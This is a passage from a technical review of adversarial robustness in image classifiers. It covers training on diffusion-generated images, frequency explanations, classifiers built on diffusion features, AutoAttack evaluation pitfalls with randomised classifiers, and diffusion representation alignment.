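Generated images could improve adversarial training simply because there are so many of them. The disappearance of robust overfitting supports this explanation, and so does an experiment by Wu and colleagues on the share of generated images in the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent for their smaller transformer after 1,000 epochs, with a 40-step PGD attack.

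| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2 | 56.9 |
| 50% | 93.3 | 71.3 |
| 80% | 94.2 | 73.5 |
| 90% | 94.4 | 73.8 |
| 100% | 94.4 | 73.6 |

The classifier did almost as well when trained only on generated images as when trained on the best mixture of real and generated ones. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network only on generated images, and it reached 71.7 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, more than any earlier network, even those trained with real images. These results suggest that enough generated images can replace real ones in training.

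Generating a large number of images is not enough on its own. Wang and colleagues compared sets of one million images made with different numbers of sampling steps. They also compared a generator that receives the class as input with one that does not, whose images have to be labeled afterwards.

| Generated images | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.6% | 54.4% |
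| Class as input, 5 steps | 35.5 | 88.9% | 57.8% |
| Class as input, 10 steps | 2.48 | 91.0% | 62.8% |
| Class as input, 20 steps | 1.82 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| No class as input, 20 steps | 1.96 | 89.8% | 62.5% |

Training on a million low-quality generated images raises robust accuracy by 3.4 points, and replacing them with high-quality ones raises it by another 5.6. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that overfitting begins sooner with low-quality images, so using more of them cannot fully make up for their poor quality.

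FID does not capture every property of the images that affects robustness, though. The ten-step images from the generator with class input have a worse FID than the 20-step images from the other generator, yet they produce a slightly more robust classifier. The gap is only 0.4 points, but that is about three times the standard deviation between training runs. More reliable labels may explain this difference. They may also explain the advantage of EDM over the older generators, because the earlier recipes used generators without class input.

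Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the most important factor. They point to a finding by Hu and colleagues that diffusion-generated images are easier to classify than real ones. An easy image probably lies far from the boundary between classes, so a classifier can give it the same label under every permitted perturbation. Keeping the label fixed for an ambiguous image may force the boundary into an awkward shape. Wang and colleagues selected the highest-scoring fifth of generated images to build the sets of one million, which would strengthen this effect.

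Wang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Training accuracy fell as they added generated images, and they infer that some of these images are hard to classify robustly. But training accuracy would also fall if the network had too many images to memorise, even if each one were easy to classify. Comparing the selected million images with a random million from the same generator would test the explanation more directly, particularly if the two sets had similar FIDs.

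### Whether frequency plays a part

Generated images might also make classifiers more robust because their fine detail is weak or wrong, so a classifier trained on them would learn to rely on coarse structure. In that case, the low-frequency bias of diffusion models would contribute to robustness, but there is little evidence for this.

Errors in fine detail vary in direction and size. Davidson and colleagues found too little high-frequency power in ImageNet samples made without fresh noise. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a study of text-to-image models as sources of training data, cites work by Corvi and colleagues in which diffusion images often had too much. The errors were small in the CIFAR-10 samples that Falck and colleagues tested.

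The effect of sampling steps also counts against this explanation. Falck and colleagues argue that large steps harm fine detail most, so images made in five steps should have the least accurate detail. If poor detail made classifiers more robust, training on these images should give high robust accuracy, but it gave the lowest of all the generated sets. The images have other faults, as their FID of 35.5 indicates, so this result does not rule out a small benefit from weaker detail.

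Experiments on real images suggest that any such benefit would be modest. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), classifiers trained on low-pass versions of CIFAR-10, with a loss that also favoured low frequencies, reached at most 11 per cent accuracy under attack. In Shao and colleagues' phase-scrambling experiments, relying on low frequencies also gave only small gains. By contrast, adding generated images to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raises accuracy under attack by 9 points or more.

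Measuring the trained classifiers' frequency sensitivity would not be enough to show whether generated images improve robustness by removing fine detail, because adversarial training shifts classifiers towards low frequencies even without generated images. Several studies covered by *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, recommend using training data with a wider variety of frequencies to counter the drawbacks of this shift. That advice is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing fine detail improves robustness.

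A direct test would change the frequencies of the generated images and keep the rest of the training recipe the same. None of the adversarial training experiments by Wang, Bartoldson, Wu, Huang and their colleagues does this. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* comes closest, with a ResNet-50 trained on high-pass and low-pass versions of real and generated images. That experiment investigates why generated images make worse training data than photographs. Its reasoning is that if the fine detail in generated images is the cause, removing it should narrow the gap. Because the experiment is about that gap, it would not show whether the spectrum of generated images makes a classifier more robust.

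Experiments that change the generator's noise have also not yet shown whether errors in the images' frequency spectrum contribute to robustness. Jiralerspong and colleagues trained generators with different noise spectra, but they judged the images by FID and a similar score and did not use them for adversarial training. The EqualSNR models of Falck and colleagues would suit such a test, because the fine detail in their images is much closer to that of real photographs. One could train one classifier on EqualSNR images and another on standard images, with equal numbers of images, matching labels and similar FIDs. A simpler version would take one set of generated images and rescale the strength of each frequency to match the average spectrum of the photographs. If errors in that spectrum contribute to robustness, a classifier trained on the corrected images should be less robust than one trained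 on the originals.

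## Training classifiers with diffusion features

Diffusion features are more likely than finished images to make a classifier prefer low frequencies, because the denoiser's activations may respond only weakly to fine detail. Some researchers train a small classifier directly on these features, while others train an ordinary classifier with them as an additional target.

### Small classifiers on frozen features

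Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, freeze a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 without labels. They average the features from one block of the denoiser over all positions and train a small head, either one linear layer or one attention layer, to predict the label from the result. Because they train only the head, and only on unattacked images, the method takes much less compute than adversarial training.

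The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four of these heads and an ordinary vision transformer. All four heads use block 8 of the denoiser. The diffusion step, out of 1,000, sets the amount of noise. APGD is a version of PGD, included in AutoAttack, that shortens its steps.

| Classifier | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head, step 10 | 81 | 61 | 60 | 4 |
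| Linear head, step 30 | 77 | 49 | 41 | 5 |
| Attention head, step 50 | 81 | 34 | 33 | 46 |
| Attention head, step 90 | 73 | 39 | 44 | 56 |
| Ordinary transformer | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best AutoAttack score, 56 per cent, is suspiciously high. AutoAttack combines APGD with three other attacks, so a classifier without randomness should score no higher under AutoAttack than under APGD alone. This score is 12 points higher than the APGD score and 17 points higher than the score under 20-step PGD, which is usually a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

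The likely cause is that the classifier draws fresh noise in each run. Buntender, who modified the attack's code in *AutoAttackFix*, explains that AutoAttack judges each attacked image on a single evaluation. If a weak perturbation succeeds once because of an unlucky draw of noise, AutoAttack does not look for a stronger one. The classifier may then label the same attacked image correctly when it draws new noise.

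The linear heads seem robust under PGD, but AutoAttack reduces their accuracy to 5 per cent or less, so PGD was failing to find perturbations that exist. A ten-step version of PGD was weaker still. It left every head about as accurate as on clean images, and even the ordinary transformer at 52 per cent. Yagoda and colleagues used this ten-step attack on ImageNet and reported 46 per cent accuracy for a linear head and 39 per cent for an attention head, so those results are weak evidence of robustness.

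The amount of noise affected robustness more than the choice of block. Under strong attacks, accuracy was low at early steps, peaked around step 150 and then declined. Under weak attacks, it fell steadily as the noise increased. The frequency explanation fits this pattern, because more noise hides more fine detail until it also hides the object. But as with purifiers, the added randomness could produce a similar curve if the attack does not average over the noise. With the schedule of Ho and colleagues, step 90 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 39 on the 0–255 pixel scale, close to the amount DiffPure adds on CIFAR-10.

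In 2026, Huang and colleagues repeated the test with expectation over transformation. The accuracy of the attention head at step 50 fell from 46.0 to 17.3 per cent, so more than half of its apparent robustness was due to the earlier attack not handling the noise properly. They did not report a new figure for the head at step 90.

They also removed the randomness by fixing the noise, and trained a linear layer on features from EDM, the diffusion model that generated Wang and colleagues' training images. This classifier resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one, but was not competitive with an adversarially trained one. Because the noise was fixed, chance differences between runs cannot explain the classifier's modest robustness.

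### The frequency map of diffusion features

Huang and colleagues then measured this linear classifier's frequency sensitivity by attacking it with 20 steps of PGD, taking the Fourier transform of each perturbation and averaging the magnitudes over many images. The perturbations had less high-frequency content than those against an ordinary classifier, and their averaged magnitudes resembled those for an adversarially trained classifier.

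Earlier research had found that masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of a picture, rely heavily on middle and high frequencies and do worse than ordinary classifiers after adversarial training. Diffusion models also learn by reconstructing pixels, so they might have had the same weakness, but Huang and colleagues suggest that the noise in the models' training images keeps them from relying on fine detail in the same way.

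Each map was scaled separately to run from 0 to 1, so the maps show how an attack distributes its power over the frequencies, but not how strongly the classifier reacts to it. A classifier could have the same map as an adversarially trained one and still be much easier to fool, as the linear classifier on diffusion features was.

On ImageNet, an ordinary vision transformer relied more on middle frequencies than either the adversarially trained one or the classifier trained on diffusion features. These features came from LightningDiT, a diffusion model that works in a latent space. An attack on them must also pass through the encoder, so the encoder may explain part of the pattern.

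### Adding diffusion features to adversarial training

Since the frozen features were not robust enough on their own, Huang and colleagues used them to guide an adversarially trained classifier. Their training loss is

L = L_AT − λ · cos(g(h(x′)), d(x_σ, y)).

L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, x′ is the attacked image, and h(x′) is the classifier's features for that image. The diffusion model receives x_σ, a noisy copy of the clean image, together with the correct label y, and returns the features d. A small three-layer network, g, converts h(x′) into the same format as d. The cosine between g's output and d is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The weight λ, set to 1.2, controls how much this similarity counts.

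To lower the loss, the classifier must extract features from an attacked image that let g predict the diffusion features of the clean one. Huang and colleagues call this extra loss term diffusion representation alignment. It lengthens training by about 4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 13 per cent on ImageNet. After training, they discard the diffusion model and g, so the classifier has no randomness that could distort AutoAttack's results.

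The table shows results in per cent, with and without alignment. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack with an l-infinity limit of 8/255 on the CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The number after each dataset is how many generated images were added to the training set, following the recipe of Wang and colleagues.

| Training set | Classifier | Clean, without | Clean, with | Robust, without | Robust, with |
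|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62 | 89.18 | 55.27 | 57.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.12 | 92.32 | 63.35 | 64.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44 | 93.17 | 67.31 | 67.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 94.35 | 95.13 | 71.31 | 72.03 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 68.34 | 69.85 | 35.72 | 36.27 |
| ImageNet, none | ConvNeXt-B | 71.91 | 74.53 | 49.40 | 51.77 |
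| ImageNet, 4 million | ConvNeXt-B | 74.40 | 76.30 | 54.34 | 56.42 |
| ImageNet, 4 million | ViT-B/16 | 74.67 | 76.86 | 54.88 | 55.53 |

Alignment improves both scores in every row. On CIFAR-10, it raises robust accuracy by 2.4 points without generated images and by 0.6 to 0.7 points with them. The diffusion model used for alignment there also produced the generated images, so alignment uses no additional data. On ImageNet, alignment improves the classifiers that started from pretrained weights and the one trained from scratch.

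Much of the gain from alignment under l-infinity attacks may reflect better recognition of objects. Without generated images, the CIFAR-10 classifier withstood the attack on 65.3 per cent of the images it labelled correctly when clean, compared with 64.7 per cent with alignment. With 20 million generated images, the share was 72.8 per cent with or without alignment. Alignment therefore helps the classifier label more clean images correctly, but the proportion of those it still labels correctly under attack stays about the same. ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet is a partial exception, because alignment raised its share from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent when training included generated images.

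Under l2 attacks, which were not part of the training, the gains were larger. On CIFAR-10 with one million generated images, robust accuracy at a limit of 0.5 rose from 66.7 to 69.2 per cent. On ImageNet at a limit of 2.0, the transformer's robust accuracy rose from 50.8 to 55.8 per cent, more than recovering the 2.5 points it had lost when Huang and colleagues added generated images. The share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack also rose, from 68 to 73 per cent, so alignment seems to improve stability as well as recognition here.

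A method without diffusion features can produce similar gains under l-infinity attacks. Huang and colleagues compare alignment with IKL, which changes the loss function of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, IKL reached 57.15 per cent robust accuracy, within about half a point of alignment. With 20 million generated images, it reached 67.75 per cent, within about 0.1 points of alignment, but lowered clean accuracy slightly, to 92.16 per cent, while alignment raised it to 93.17.

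Huang and colleagues also adversarially trained the diffusion model's encoder itself, with a classification layer on top. Without generated images, it reached 87.8 per cent clean and 55.8 per cent robust accuracy, a little better than a WideResNet-34-10 without alignment but worse than one with it. Each epoch also took 1.35 times as long. In this test, the features were more useful as a target for another network than as the starting point for a classifier.

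### Replacing the diffusion features

To find out which property of the features matters, Huang and colleagues replaced them with other targets. The table gives results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with one million generated images.

| Alignment target | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l-infinity 8/255 | Robust accuracy, l2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 400 epochs | 91.12% | 63.35% | 66.70% |
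| None, 800 epochs | 91.43% | 63.96% | 66.72% |
| EDM features, 400 epochs | 92.32% | 64.09% | 69.19% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 features | 91.59% | 63.60% | 68.73% |
| Features of a classifier trained on noisy images | – | 62.62% | – |

The last row most directly tests whether exposure to noise explains the benefit. Huang and colleagues trained the encoder of the diffusion model's U-Net to classify images with the same noise that they use when reading the diffusion features. It classified about as accurately as a linear layer on the diffusion features, but aligning with it gave a robust accuracy of 62.62 per cent, lower than without alignment. Training on noisy images is therefore not enough to produce a useful target for alignment. Similarly, the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues trained on noisy images gained shape bias but hardly any general robustness.

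Huang and colleagues conclude that the generative objective is critical. The control supports a weaker conclusion, because the two encoders differ in other ways. The classifier was trained at a single noise level, whereas EDM was trained at many. A classifier also only has to separate ten classes and can discard all other information, while a denoiser has to keep enough to restore the image. This richer target might help even if the network that supplied it could not generate images.

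*Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that good features come mainly from learning to remove noise, and that the rest of the diffusion process contributes less. The researchers changed a diffusion transformer step by step and measured the ImageNet accuracy of a linear layer trained on its frozen features. One series of changes raised accuracy from 57.5 to 63.4 per cent, even though it made the generated images much worse, raising FID from 11.6 to 93.2. In a later version, training at one noise level instead of many lowered accuracy only from 64.5 to 61.5 per cent. They did not test robustness, so it remains possible that a good generator matters more for alignment than for clean accuracy.

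Another difference between the targets is that EDM, unlike the noise-trained classifier, receives the correct label along with the noisy image. Some of the benefit could come from label information in EDM's features, although the adversarial training loss uses the same label. Using features from a diffusion model trained without labels would remove this difference.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on far more images than EDM but was a less useful alignment target, so the benefit does not depend on a large external image dataset. Doubling the training length without alignment raised robust accuracy under the l-infinity attack almost as much as alignment did, but did not change accuracy under the l2 attack.

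On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues tried features from DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, which learn without denoising. Training collapsed within a few epochs with all three, even when they reduced λ from 1.2 to 0.1. They suggest that these features are unstable when the input changes, so the alignment term conflicts with adversarial training.

A failed run is weak evidence for that explanation. The ImageNet classifiers in the main experiments started from DINOv3's weights, so their features should have been close to the DINOv3 target at first. A collapse even with a very small λ could point to a numerical problem. LightningDiT's features also needed special treatment before they worked well, because two of their channels had abnormally large values. Training curves for the same alignment on clean images would show whether the conflict comes from the attacks or from the targets.

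### The noise level as a test of frequency

The method's sensitivity to the noise level is another test of the low-frequency explanation, though Huang and colleagues did not present it as one. They normally read EDM's features at σ = 0.1, with pixel values from −1 to 1, and repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment at three other noise levels.

The last column of the table shows how much of a 16-cycle wave the best linear denoiser would keep at each noise level. A 16-cycle wave is the finest horizontal or vertical wave in a CIFAR-10 image. The calculation uses the earlier example spectrum, rescaled for 32-pixel images.

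| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l-infinity 8/255 | Share of a 16-cycle wave kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.48% | 64.30% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 92.32% | 64.09% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 92.37% | 64.07% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 92.11% | 63.91% | 11% |

If the features helped because noise had hidden the fine detail, more noise should have made them more useful. Instead, robust accuracy fell by 0.4 points from the lowest noise level to the highest, a change only about twice the variation between training runs. The default noise level also hides little of the fine detail. The denoiser could still respond weakly to fine detail at all four levels for some other reason, and frequency maps at each level would show whether it does.

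### Lower sensitivity to low frequencies

The features might make a classifier more robust by shifting its sensitivity towards low frequencies. To examine this, Huang and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the loss gradient with respect to the image for the classifier trained with alignment, then subtracted the same quantity for the classifier trained without it. Unlike the scaled maps of the attacks, this difference shows whether sensitivity rises or falls at each frequency.

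Alignment with diffusion features reduced the gradient overall, with the largest reduction at low frequencies. This differs from a simple shift towards low frequencies, which would have reduced sensitivity at high frequencies and left it unchanged or raised it at low ones. Alignment with the noise-trained classifier instead increased sensitivity at middle and high frequencies.

Adversarially trained classifiers are already most sensitive to low frequencies, so they have the most sensitivity to lose there. If the gradient is 10 at a low frequency and 1 at a high one, a 10 per cent reduction everywhere removes 1 from the first and 0.1 from the second, so the difference map shows the largest drop at the low frequency. The result therefore does not show that alignment turns the classifier away from low frequencies. Dividing the two gradient maps instead of subtracting them would show whether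 the proportions changed.

Diffusion features looked promising because they reacted weakly to high frequencies, but this does not seem to explain what the classifier gained from them. Adversarial training had already reduced the classifier's sensitivity to high frequencies. Alignment with the features also made its gradient smaller, which reduces the effect of an attacker's small perturbations. By contrast, Chan and colleagues' regulariser could move the gradient to lower frequencies without making it smaller, and gave no robustness on its own.

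Huang and colleagues tested their classifiers only against adversarial attacks. They could also test the same classifiers, without further training, on the common corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. If alignment reduces sensitivity across the spectrum, it should not cause the trade-off that Yin and colleagues found between robustness to noise and robustness to fog.

### More varied features

Huang and colleagues favour an explanation based on the variety of the features. They measured how evenly images spread through the feature space and how far an attack moves an image within it. Adversarial training made features more stable under attack but less spread out. Diffusion features were both more stable and noticeably more spread out than those of an ordinary classifier, so aligning a classifier's features with them might restore some of the variety that adversarial training removes.

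To test this, they counted how many dimensions of feature space a trained classifier uses. They found the principal components of the features, the directions in which the features vary most, and kept only the strongest. The first column of the table gives the number of components needed to retain 99 per cent of the original clean accuracy, and the second gives the number at which robust accuracy is highest. All the classifiers are WideResNet-28-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

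| Training | Components for clean accuracy | Components for highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14 | 9 |
| With alignment | 42 | 22 |
| With generated images | 11 | 11 |
| With generated images and alignment | 15 | 23 |

Training on generated images reduces the number of components the classifier needs for clean accuracy, while alignment increases it. With both, the classifier needs 15 components for clean accuracy but is most robust with 23. Some components that contribute little to clean accuracy therefore appear to help under attack. Including more than 23 lowers robust accuracy, which suggests that perturbations exploit the weakest components.

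These counts fit the idea that generated images and alignment work in different ways, so their effects can add. They do not show which frequencies are involved, since one component can respond to both coarse and fine structure. They also do not show that using more components causes robustness, as generated images lowered the first count but raised robust accuracy far more than alignment did.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a classifier's features from a small number of active parts. Reconstruction became more accurate when training included generated images, and alignment improved it further. Alignment also made the active parts point in more distinct directions, but generated images did not. One hypothesis is that attacks exploit overlap between features that share the same dimensions, so reducing the overlap would give attacks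 less to exploit. However, the experiment did not vary the overlap separately from the training method.

*On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why diffusion features might be more varied. It analyses training data that combine a useful signal with noise. When the number of examples multiplied by the squared signal-to-noise ratio is of constant order, a classifier learns mainly the signal or mainly the noise, while a diffusion model learns both to a similar degree. This resembles Li, Kumar and Pathak's explanation of why generative classifiers avoid shortcuts.

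The argument does not depend on spatial frequency, although the paper also cites the low-frequency preference as a reason for robustness. Learning more of the noise may not be an advantage. If a classifier were aligned with such features, its own training loss would still determine which of them it uses.

Huang and colleagues originally investigated alignment because, among the CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench, robustness correlated weakly with having features similar to those of EDM. Many of these classifiers had trained on images from diffusion models, which could make both their features more similar to EDM's and their predictions more robust. As Huang and colleagues point out, more robust classifiers also tend to be more accurate on clean images. The alignment experiments are much better evidence because they add the diffusion features while keeping the rest of the training recipe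 the same.

### Features from models trained with different noise

None of these experiments changes the frequencies at which the diffusion model itself adds noise. Doing so would test whether the features depend on the usual order of generation, from low to high frequencies. No published study appears to compare the features of a standard model with those of one trained with frequency-equalised noise, such as EqualSNR.

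Falck and colleagues evaluated only the images their EqualSNR models generated. Jiralerspong and colleagues proposed that the choice of noise has a "direct influence on the model's representation of the data", but they too measured only the quality of generated images.

The kind of noise appears to affect clean accuracy. When Chen and colleagues added noise directly to the pixels of 256-pixel images, a linear layer on the resulting features reached only 23.6 per cent on ImageNet. When they first reduced each 16-pixel patch to its leading principal components and added noise there, accuracy rose to 65.1 per cent. In photographs, those components are mainly smooth patterns, so the noise fell mostly on the coarse structure of each patch. But the reduction also removed most of each patch's fine detail from the network's input. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the small number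 of dimensions, but their experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the change in frequencies.

In *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing robustness, although they did not use diffusion models. They damaged ImageNet pictures in different ways, trained networks to restore them and then trained the same networks to classify. Their own method randomly removes either the low or the high frequencies. The table gives the networks' accuracy under a PGD attack, without adversarial training.

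| Task before classification | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 3.4% |
| Restore shrunken images | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| Restore blurred images | 17.2% | 2.0% |
| Remove noise | 24.3% | 1.8% |
| Restore missing low or high frequencies | 24.4% | 2.3% |

Learning to remove noise made the transformer slightly more robust but the ResNet-50 less robust, so any benefit of denoising may depend on the network that learns it. Shrinking and blurring both remove fine detail but led to different scores for the transformer, so the affected frequencies do not determine the result. Xie and colleagues also trained transformers to restore only low or only high frequencies, and these had nearly the same clean accuracy, 82.3 and 82.4 per cent. They did not report the robustness of either, which would have been the most informative comparison here.

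One could directly test whether the low-to-high generation order makes diffusion features useful by training two denoisers with the same architecture on the same images, one with white noise and one with frequency-equalised noise (EqualSNR), and using each as the target in Huang and colleagues' method. If the order matters, the EqualSNR target should help less. EqualSNR also gives errors in fine detail more weight during training, so a third denoiser, trained with white noise and the same weighting, would be needed to separate the two effects. Taking the features of all three from clean images would keep differences in the added noise from affecting the comparison.
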